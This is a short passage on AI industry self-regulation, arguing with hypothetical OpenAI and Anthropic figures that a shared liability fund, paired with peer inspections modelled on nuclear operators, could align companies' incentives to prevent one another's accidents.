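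The largest gap may be shared liability. In the 2004 review *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox noted that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. AI companies have some experience of this, since a frightening model from one can bring restrictions on all of them. But an accident at OpenAI could also send its customers to Anthropic. If the new restrictions cost Anthropic $2 billion and the accident brought it $3 billion in new business, Anthropic would be $1 billion better off and would have little commercial reason to spend money preventing accidents at OpenAI.

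A common liability fund could reverse this. If five companies had to share $10 billion in damages equally, Anthropic would owe $2 billion and end up $1 billion worse off. But the fund would also cut OpenAI's bill from $10 billion to $2 billion, which could make OpenAI less careful. Nuclear operators limit this problem by inspecting one another and letting the ratings affect insurance costs. An AI fund would need a similar system, so that a company with poor controls paid more before it had an accident.
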